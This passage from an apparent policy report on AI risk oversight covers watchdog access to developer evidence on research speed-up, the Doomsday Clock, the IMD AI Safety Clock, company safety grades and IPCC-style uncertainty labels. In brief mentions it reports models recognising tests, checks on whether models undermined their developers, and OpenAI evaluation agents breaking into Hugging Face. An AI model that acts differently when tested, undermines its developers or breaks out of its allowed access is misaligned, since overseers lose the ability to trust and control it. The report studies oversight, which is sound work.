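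More tests through a public interface will not solve this problem. Hiding the questions from the developer, as in the Gemini pilot, does not stop the model from recognising them as test questions. Records of ordinary use are better evidence, which is why one of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to check whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal work. Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this works only while the reasoning reliably reflects what the model does. Goodfire's approach of examining activity inside the model depends less on what the model writes, but researchers can so far interpret only some of that activity.

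### Checking a claim about research speed

A developer might state that its newest model has not doubled the pace of the company's own research. This claim matters because AI that speeds up AI research would leave everyone else less time to prepare. Anthropic's case shows what a watchdog could learn about such a claim at each level of access.

The watchdog would get Anthropic's own estimates of speed-up from public documents. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, gave a median speed-up of two times, as estimated by staff who used the model heavily. An online post by wunan reproduces the reaction of METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that these staff were overestimating but objected that Anthropic offered very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration. The cards for two autumn 2026 models put the company's acceleration at 1.5 times or more in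 one case and about 1.7 times in the other.

The watchdog could run its own trial through a public interface. METR (2026) compared how long software developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made them 19 per cent slower. In a later trial, some of the same people took about 18 per cent less time with AI, making them roughly 1.2 times as fast. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval, 38 per cent less time, is only 1.6 times as fast. This result also seems to support the claim, but METR warned that the experiment had missed many of the developers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI. The participants worked on open-source software, not on training frontier models, and did not have Anthropic's unreleased models.

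Testing before release would show whether the new model was better at programming, but not how much Anthropic's researchers use it or how quickly their projects now advance.

Access to internal records can change what outside reviewers conclude. In May, METR (2026) used some non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, and thought the company had not adequately supported it. METR then studied Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, in a project separate from the embedded programme. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the figure was 1.9. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential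 RSI in 2027* that outsiders who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. The same calculation across METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.6. Several models contributed during this period, so the newest one probably accounts for only part of the increase. But researchers may work more than twice as fast and still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, in which case the pace of improvement would understate their speed-up. Employees guessed that they were up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

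Hardly any outsiders can check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a second group of assessors under the same confidentiality terms.

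An embedded assessor could ask for better evidence than the existing records contain. The company could randomly assign some research tasks to staff with the newest model and others to staff with the previous one, and the assessor could compare the results. This would take some working time, but it would measure how much the newest model adds over the previous one.

An inspector with legal powers could find out whether the company had hidden something by reading the redacted evidence and questioning staff under oath. The inspector would still have to interpret the evidence, which both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to do. On present figures, the claim is probably true of the newest model alone but too close to call for all the company's AI systems together.

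## Publishing the danger as a clock or a grade

Few people will read METR's analysis of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and a minister with ten minutes to spare could not judge it. A watchdog body that wants to reach these people must reduce its findings to something that fits in a headline. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does this with the Doomsday Clock. A Swiss business school has copied the idea for AI, and an American non-profit gives AI companies letter grades.

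### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

The Doomsday Clock's first setting was a design choice, not an assessment of danger. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists became a magazine in 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the cover. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because it "suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The setting first reflected danger in 1949, when the Bulletin moved the hand after the first Soviet atomic test. The magazine's editor chose the setting until 1973, according to Lifehacker (2018).

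Today the Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Clock once a year. It consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Khalid, who attended one of the deciding meetings, reports that it took place in Chicago in November. The Bulletin announces the result in January, with a statement of reasons and a longer essay on each danger.

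The board does not publish a fixed set of data that it works from. Members bring what they know about their own subjects and argue. In a 2021 interview reprinted in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said the experts have to put nuance aside and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same, which they find very uncomfortable.

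Midnight originally meant nuclear war. It now means a global catastrophe caused by any man-made technology, though the Bulletin does not specify in its 2026 statement how large a disaster would count. The meaning of the distance to midnight is also unclear. The Bulletin calls the Clock an indicator of the world's vulnerability in that statement. Bronson said it represented the likelihood of a catastrophe, and the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes it as the time humanity has left to avert one. These are different quantities. For example, if two nuclear powers settle a border dispute, war becomes less likely, but the world remains just as vulnerable to their missiles.

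| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The designer's eye |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers avoiding direct confrontation |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
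| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear and climate dangers, misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, and leaders' rejection of negotiation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggression and nationalism among the major powers |

By the time of Bronson's interview, the Bulletin had moved the hand forward 16 times and back eight times. It has since moved the hand forward three more times. It last moved the hand away from midnight in 2010.

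### AI in the Clock statements

In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board left the clock at 90 seconds to midnight and called the claim that AI might threaten human existence "highly contested". It reasoned that AI can do physical harm only through a link to devices, and that if someone connected ChatGPT to the nuclear launch button, the existential threat would come from the weapons. The board was surer about AI's power to spread false information, its use by authoritarian governments to watch their citizens, and weapons that select targets without a human. It also warned, in a passage quoted in Tech.co's *What Is the Doomsday Clock and How Is AI Impacting It?*, that language models might help people who lack the necessary knowledge obtain and use biological agents.

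In 2025 the board drew attention to armies' use of AI to choose targets in Ukraine and the Middle East. A year later it wrote that the United States, Russia and China were building AI into their armed forces despite the dangers. *Disruptive technologies*, the longer essay from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers nuclear command in more detail. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might support it. The board replied that relying too heavily on a system nobody can inspect could be dangerous even with a human in charge. It also criticised the American government for revoking an earlier order on AI safety, and asked the three powers to discuss rules for military AI.

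Neither the 2026 statement nor the essay discusses AI agents escaping human control. The board treats AI mainly as something that makes nuclear war, epidemics and disinformation more dangerous. That view is defensible and close to the misuse account, but it means the move from 89 to 85 seconds does not reflect the danger that most worries Bengio or Christiano. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than six months after the statement.

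### The Clock as a measure

The Clock ranks years by danger, but the gaps between settings have no fixed size. In 1963 the Bulletin moved the hand back five minutes, largely because of one treaty, the test ban. In 2026 it moved the hand forward four seconds in response to three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, a growing arms race, record heat and much else. The first move was 75 times as large, though the Bulletin does not claim that the test ban mattered 75 times as much as all the troubles of 2025 together. When it moved the hand by one second in 2025, it explained that so close to midnight even one second should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. Seconds near midnight must therefore count for more than seconds further away, but nobody has said how much more.

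Even the order of the settings is open to question, because a reader who concludes that 2026 is more dangerous than 1953 has to assume that two groups working seventy years apart applied the same standard. They also judged different dangers, since the Clock covered only nuclear weapons until 2007. The board may also run out of room on the dial. The New Statesman complains that the hand has never stood further back than 17 minutes, which it compares to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The comparison holds only if the dial represents a whole day, but the complaint is sound because people learn very little about this year from a permanent alarm.

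Combining the dangers into one setting also hides information. If arms control improved while AI became more dangerous, the hand might not move. When the board left it at 90 seconds in 2024, readers could not tell from the setting whether every danger had stayed the same or some had grown while others shrank.

Critics most often cite the Cuban missile crisis. According to History Hit's *What is the Doomsday Clock?*, the hand stood at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, when it moved back to twelve. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* notes that it didn't move in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Rabinowitch, then the editor, later explained that he wanted the Clock to reflect lasting changes in the danger rather than every turn in the struggle between the powers. By that standard the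 1963 move was reasonable, since the crisis had frightened both governments into making a treaty. But the Clock could not have helped a family in Washington decide whether to leave on 27 October 1962.

Setting the clock once a year makes this problem worse, as The New Polis points out. When the board set it in January 2026, it could not take account of the war that soon broke out in Iran. Developers release several generations of AI models a year, so an AI clock set annually would usually be out of date.

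Critics also object that there is no method to examine. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the 'Doomsday Clock' Seriously* says that the setting is not based on any equation or data, and the New Statesman asks whether anyone has peer-reviewed it. Improve the News' *'Doomsday Clock' Kept at 90 Seconds to Midnight* includes a more political charge, that the hand moves towards midnight under Republican presidents and away from it under Democrats. In fact, six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents.

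The Bulletin accepts much of the criticism about method. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* quotes Bronson telling the *Washington Post* that the Clock was "not a model spitting out a number" but a judgement among experts. She told *Esquire* that the Clock worked because its bluntness gave people something to talk about when the science put them off.

This is a fair answer to Mediaite, since people often make sensible judgements without equations, but a weaker one to readers who want to know what the judgement was. The board could keep the clock's single hand and blunt headline while adding a small table showing how many members thought each danger had grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

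### The IMD AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 Michael Wade, a professor at IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched an AI Safety Clock, which has no connection to the Bulletin. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Midnight is the point at which AGI outside human control could do significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight, and in a 2026 reading it was at 18 minutes.

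IMD's *AI Safety Clock* explains that the setting depends on three dimensions of AI:

- sophistication, or how well systems reason and solve problems;
- autonomy, or how far they can work without people;
- execution, or how far they can affect the physical world, for instance through robots, power grids and weapons.

Good regulation can slow the clock or turn it back. IMD's team tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a proprietary dashboard, and adds its own research and experts' opinions. The team's reasons for the 18-minute setting include the release of four major models within 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business, and American pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards for military use.

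This clock's scope suits the loss-of-control account better than the Doomsday Clock's does, because autonomy and access correspond roughly to two of the conditions that Bengio names. But this clock does not separately track whether systems have misaligned goals, so an agent that became both more capable and more obedient would apparently still move the hand forward.

IMD does not publish the scores or the rule that turns them into minutes. Wade wrote in Time that the clock was "based on hard data" and that the world was about halfway to uncontrolled AGI. He seems to have read the dial as a proportion, since 29 minutes to midnight is about halfway through the last hour. Read the same way, the 2026 setting would put the world 70 per cent of the way there. But IMD says that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI and that few, if any, true experts on the subject exist. That is hard to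 reconcile with Wade's claim that the world was about halfway there.

Journalists write more about AI each year, partly because more people use it, so a team that reads thousands of news feeds will find more alarming stories even if the danger per system stays the same. IMD may correct for this, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

The harshest criticism comes from Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks*. It points out that Wade's post depends on money from TONOMUS, a subsidiary of the Saudi development project NEOM, and that the Bulletin has specialists publishing research and analysis behind its clock while IMD has nothing comparable. It also argues that fear of godlike machines is a form of advertising for AI and, as Bender said of the 2023 statement on extinction, a distraction from present harms. The complaint about expertise is the most serious.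 The one about funding is weaker, because a Saudi technology firm has no obvious interest in a clock used to call for stricter regulation. But IMD sells courses on AI to executives, so it gains from attention to the subject whether the clock moves toward midnight or away from it. Publishing the method would let readers confirm or dismiss these suspicions.

### A fire alarm and a forecasting clock

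A proposal that circulated in 2023 among people worried about AGI drew a different lesson from the Bulletin. It built on a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that there was no fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm not only informs people of a fire but also lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two other people in the room had been told to ignore it.

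The 2023 proposal was for a public alarm of this kind, modelled on the Clock. It would give the year, or perhaps the month, in which to expect AGI, and would need to define AGI in one sentence. Evaluators were already testing models for dangerous abilities, but they reported to developers and specialists, so their work could not give the public an excuse to worry openly.

The social reasoning is persuasive, but a date is a poor alarm. It would probably shift by months or years as forecasters changed their minds, and people stop listening to a warning that changes every quarter. A date also doesn't measure how dangerous AGI will be, so someone who thinks of AI as normal technology could accept an early date and see no reason to act. The proposal would also have to define AGI in one sentence, when the field has disagreed for years about what counts.

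Others have tried to base a clock on a formula, which the Bulletin's lacks. A user of Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts and shows the median, set up a clock that converted the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 into minutes. Anyone can check such a clock, and it can move on any day of the year. But another user quickly noticed that the hand would drift away from midnight even if the world became no safer, because fewer years would remain until 2100. If the danger were constant at 0.02 per cent a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 1.5 per cent in 2025 but only 0.5 per cent in 2075. The second user suggested asking about the next hundred years instead, which fixes the drift but does not make the forecasts more reliable.

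Metaculus users also give an even chance that the Doomsday Clock will reach midnight by December 2097. They are predicting what a committee will announce, which depends on the committee still being able to meet.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The index grades developers' safety practices. This is a narrower task than estimating how close the world is to disaster, so it doesn't require a theory that connects today's models to extinction.

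According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition, using public information and the companies' survey answers. The six categories were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The graders look at specific indicators within each category, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models.

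| Company | Rank | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2 | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 4 | Passed |
| Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | 5 and 6 | Passed |
| xAI | 7 | F |
| DeepSeek | 8 | F |
| Mistral | 9 | F |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the numerical scores. On the usual American scale a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B− 2.7, so the institute appears to round down. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B− and OpenAI a C+. Rounding down is a reasonable convention, but it hides the fact that OpenAI was much closer to a C+ than to Google DeepMind, which got the same letter.

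No company earned an A in any category. The graders called the whole industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", and in the previous edition they had given companies only Ds and Fs in that category, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's C+ is therefore an average that includes a very poor performance on the subject many readers would care about most.

A regular index is good at recording change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and several developers dropped their bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the graders also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone can check such a finding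 by comparing two versions of a company's policy, whereas there is no comparable way to check a four-second change to the Doomsday Clock.

Mistral, a French company that the institute graded for the first time, objected that the framework did not suit its approach. It publishes open models, which users can download and alter. A developer that does this can't monitor how people use its model or withdraw it after a mistake, so it will tend to score badly on any list of controls designed for companies that keep their models on their own servers. The three Chinese developers also publish open models and also finished in the bottom half. This doesn't fully excuse Mistral, which could still test a model for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. But a reader can't tell from one overall grade how much of Mistral's F is due to openness and how much to neglect, so separate rankings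 for open and closed models would help.

Not answering the survey probably lowered some grades as well. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer and failed. Alibaba did not answer either but passed, which suggests that a company does not automatically get an F for not answering. Still, a careful company that disclosed nothing might get the same grade as a careless one, and the institute can defend this only by saying that openness is part of safety.

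The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. It lists a Pro-Human AI Declaration among its current projects, and in 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The outside graders give the index some independence from these campaigns, but other people could reasonably choose different categories or disagree that seeking military contracts counts against a company's safety.

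eWeek warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, and OpenAI supplied an example within days. In the July index it came top in risk assessment, thanks to a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. That same month, agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face. The two facts are compatible, since a company can run many tests and isolate them badly. But somebody who had read the top mark as a prediction would have been misled, and by early December the institute had not published a newer edition.

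The grades also do not measure the danger from the industry as a whole, so they cannot replace an assessment of it. If every developer improved from a C to a B while its models became ten times as capable, the public might face more risk. Grades suit a watchdog that wants to influence companies, because each company can see how to improve its grade.

### How weights move the hand

An invented index shows how much depends on choices that IMD keeps private. Suppose a watchdog scores AI from 0 to 100 on capability, autonomy and access to the physical world, with higher scores meaning more danger. It then turns a weighted average of the scores into minutes on a 60-minute dial:

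minutes to midnight = 60 × (1 − (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / 100)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to 1. Suppose the scores are 80, 65 and 20. With equal weights, the average is 55, and the hand stands at 27 minutes to midnight. If the watchdog decides that capability matters most and changes the weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average becomes 48 + 19.5 + 2 = 69.5, and the hand moves to about 18 minutes to midnight even though nothing in the world has changed.

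| Rule | Combined score | Minutes to midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55 | 27 |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 69.5 | 18.3 |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Scores multiplied as fractions | 10.4 | 53.8 |

The change in weights moves the hand by almost nine minutes. IMD's clock moved eleven minutes between 2024 and 2026, and IMD said at the start that it expected to update its methodology as well as its data. Much of that movement probably reflects real events, given IMD's account of new models, agents and robots, but outsiders cannot separate the effect of those events from the effect of any change in method.

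The last row shows why averaging may be the wrong way to combine the scores. IMD argues that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it cannot act on the world. But with an average, a system that scored 100 for capability, 100 for autonomy and 0 for access would set the clock at 20 minutes to midnight. If the watchdog multiplied the scores instead, a zero on any dimension would set it at 60 minutes. People who share Bengio's view that loss of control requires several conditions at once should therefore prefer something closer to multiplication. Those who think that one very capable system could soon obtain its own access might still choose the average.

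The weights express a view about what makes AI dangerous, so no measurement can settle them. The watchdog should publish them alongside the separate scores, and preferably announce them before it collects the year's data, so that nobody can suspect it of choosing weights to get a headline. When it changes the weights, it should recalculate the earlier settings with the new ones and publish both series. It could also show how much the result depends on the weights. With scores of 80, 65 and 20, for example, different weights could put the hand anywhere between 12 and 48 minutes. A reader who saw that range would take a two-minute move less seriously.

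Publishing the weights of an index that grades companies can lead a company to work on whatever earns the most points for the least effort. Graders can reduce this by choosing indicators that are hard to fake, such as a full report by an outside tester.

### Evidence that such symbols work

Hardly anyone has tested whether the Doomsday Clock changes what people believe or what governments do. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, traces the Clock's resets as attempts at securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies unusual measures. He finds that the scientists' written arguments appealed to reason, while the symbol appealed to emotion. He doubts that an image could make something a security issue unless institutions had already begun to treat it as one. The Clock could refer to a threat that ministries, treaties and armies dealt with. Loss of control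 over AI had much less institutional attention when Wade launched his clock.

A study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found a relationship between the Clock's settings and patterns of mortality and mental health in the United States. The study cannot show that the Clock affected anyone's health. Wars and political tension can change the Clock's setting and also distress people directly, and any two series that drift over decades are likely to be correlated.

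Experiments on other warnings are more informative, although none used a clock. *Motivating parents to protect their children from wildfire smoke* reports an experiment in which parents saw graphics of an air quality index. In one scenario, parents who saw a high level of risk rated their support for protective policies, such as moving outdoor events indoors, at 5.18 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.88 among those who saw a moderate level. With longer exposure to smoke, the figures were 5.29 and 4.83. A higher reading on a simple scale can therefore raise support for action, but the effect was modest, and parents in both groups already favoured the policies. Unlike a clock for AGI, the index also rests on measured pollution and suggests an obvious remedy.

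Graphics about nuclear war have had effects too. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* tested several formats for advice on preparing for a nuclear attack on a diverse national sample of Americans and found infographics the most effective. In another study, reported by IFLScience, participants read fictional news reports of nuclear attacks, and half of them first saw graphics on the famine that a nuclear winter could cause. Support for retaliation was 16 per cent lower among the Americans who saw the graphics and 13 per cent lower among the Britons. These graphics showed specific consequences, such as the estimate that more than five billion people would die in a war between the United States and Russia, whereas the Doomsday Clock shows only that some unspecified catastrophe is near.

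Repetition may also weaken a symbol. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the writer says of the latest setting that he doesn't feel he needs the reminder. That is one journalist's reaction, but it fits the New Statesman's complaint about an alarm that never stops.

A new watchdog body could test how people respond to a symbol before adopting it. It could show one random group of people a clock, another a company report card, a third a short paragraph on what had changed and what would help, and a fourth nothing. A month later it could ask all four what they remembered, how dangerous they thought AI was and which policies they supported. It should test good news as well as bad, because it will have to report both, and a symbol that worries people when the danger grows but doesn't reassure them when it shrinks would be of limited use.

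## Estimating risk with expert judgement and risk models

The people who set a clock or award a grade need estimates of risk. Few records of harm from AI exist, so they have to rely on expert judgement, a model of how harm might occur, or both. A watchdog body that publishes these estimates also has to tell readers how much to trust each one. The IPCC has been refining its way of doing this since about 2000.

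### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

Without a shared vocabulary, one author may write "likely" for a chance of 55 per cent and another for 95 per cent. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues give authors two separate scales. Confidence expresses how far the authors trust a finding. It depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree, and it has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood expresses the probability of an outcome, using words with fixed ranges:

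| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A coin toss illustrates why the IPCC needs separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads can say with very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. If they were then handed a bent coin that nobody had tossed, they would have no idea what the chance of heads was. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" for that sort of ignorance, but to describe the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust" and the agreement as "low", "medium" or "high".

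The choice of label depends on how much the authors know. If they barely understand what drives a quantity, they should describe only the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they can usually add a level of confidence. They should give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. They also have to write a "traceable account" of each important judgement, so that readers can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the label.

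### Findings about AI that could carry labels

A watchdog body could apply these rules to AI with few changes. The table gives one plausible set of labels for findings discussed in earlier sections, though experts might reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Finding | Possible label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI in cyberattacks | None, because it is a fact | The evidence is overwhelming |
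| In a year's time, AI agents will complete longer tasks than today | Very likely | Researchers have measured the trend for years and can check the result |
| Anthropic's models are improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before | Medium confidence | METR had good access, but few outsiders can check its evidence |
| AI is making biological attacks easier | Medium confidence, with no probability | Studies show the direction but not the size |
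| Humans will permanently lose control of AI this century | Limited evidence, low agreement | Nobody has observed the process |

A minister might misread the last label, taking "limited evidence" to mean that the danger is small. Splitting the finding would help. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge causes and effects separately when one depends on the other. Experts might agree that an AI agent in control of a power grid could do enormous damage but disagree about whether any agent will get that control, and a single label for both claims would hide their agreement.

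Readers may misunderstand probability words even when a report uses a fixed vocabulary. There is evidence that people interpret the same word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, so a body writing about catastrophes should print the numbers beside the words. The wording around a number also affects how people interpret it. People take a 10 per cent chance of dying as worse news than a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors consider stating the risk both ways.

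### How expert elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. It begins with a precise question, such as what share of ransomware attacks on companies of a certain size will succeed next year if the attackers have an AI system that can do a specified task. A vague question like "Will AI make ransomware much worse?" is useless, because two experts can answer yes and mean different things.

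Even professional forecasters can misreport what a survey question measured. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the panel had instead been asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An answer of 23 could come from an expert who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", or from one who saw a 23 per cent chance that everyone would choose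 it and otherwise expected nobody to. The institute has since corrected the wording.

Next, the experts answer separately. For a study of cyberattacks, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, used a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two, and wrote down their reasons. An expert might say 8 per cent, with a range of 5 to 15 per cent, and be 80 per cent sure of the range. Asking this way reduces some of the errors people make when judging their own certainty.

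The experts discuss their estimates only after each has made their own, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest for the same reason that IPCC authors write down their own assessments before a meeting. In SaferAI's study, superforecasters led an online discussion of the estimates and the reasons for them. Each expert then revised their estimates alone, so nobody had to change their mind, or refuse to, in front of colleagues.

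The organisers then have to combine the answers. SaferAI gave all its experts equal weight. Its computer program picked one expert at random, drew a full set of values from that expert's estimates, and repeated this many times, so the final result still showed the experts' disagreement. A simple average would have hidden it. If one expert puts the chance of success at 2 per cent and another at 20, the average is 11 per cent, which neither of them believes. Organisers could instead give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This is hard for AI's effect on crime, where hardly any answers are known, but short-term forecasts could serve as the test.

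All this takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single type of attack had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert could have to give 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a reason. Some answers were still odd. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the starting figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

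A watchdog should publish the spread of experts' forecasts as well as the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Publishing only a typical expert's range would therefore leave out about half the uncertainty.

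### The record of AI forecasters

The panel's forecasts of AI test scores have tended to be too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In an earlier study, it found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests.

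The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still off by four years, but scores on a test this small can rise sharply when a model solves a few more problems.

A survey in April and May 2026 is harder to explain away. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the longest programming task that an AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from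 the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The UN Panel put the doubling time for task length at between four and seven months, and the experts seem to have expected the slower rate. If that range also applies at an 80 per cent success rate, doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours in April gives about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the same as the experts' figure. Doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours. The median expert expected AI systems to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028, but even the slower trend, starting from the May result, would reach eight hours by about March 2027.

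Trends can slow down, so the experts may still be right about 2030. But a watchdog could publish a simple extrapolation beside its panel's forecast and ask members who expect a slower trend to explain what will cause the slowdown. It could also track each member's accuracy, so that readers can adjust for people who are consistently too low and the organisers can find out which members do better. The institute plans to use its results in this way.

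These misses are much weaker evidence about forecasts of harm. An expert may underestimate how quickly AI learns to program and still overestimate how many people it will hurt, because harm also depends on adoption, defences and criminals' choices. Most of the panel's long-range forecasts also remain untested. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed and, if they did, expected it in 2050. The definition required AI to beat nine out of ten professionals at almost all of their non-physical work. It will be a long time before anyone can score the later half of that forecast.

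### Scenario-based estimation

Experts asked to estimate the total annual damage from AI-assisted crime would do little more than guess. A risk model breaks the question into smaller ones that experts know something about. Jackson and colleagues compare the two leading ways of doing this for AI, scenario-based estimation and Bayesian networks. Several of these researchers helped to develop one method or the other, so their comparison is well informed but not independent.

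In scenario-based estimation, analysts pick a set of representative attacks, each with a type of attacker, target and method. They describe each attack with four factors and multiply them:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The modellers first estimate each factor as it would be without AI, mostly from police reports, surveys and past cases. Then they choose test scores that give some indication of how useful AI is to an attacker, and ask experts how each factor would change if criminals had a system with a given score. Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a range of annual damage in dollars, with a probability for each part of the range.

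This method's main strength is that critics can see which number they disagree with. Its main weakness is that the total leaves out any attack the analysts did not model. The attackers in the model also get better while the defenders stay the same, unless the analysts separately estimate how defenders respond.

### Bayesian networks

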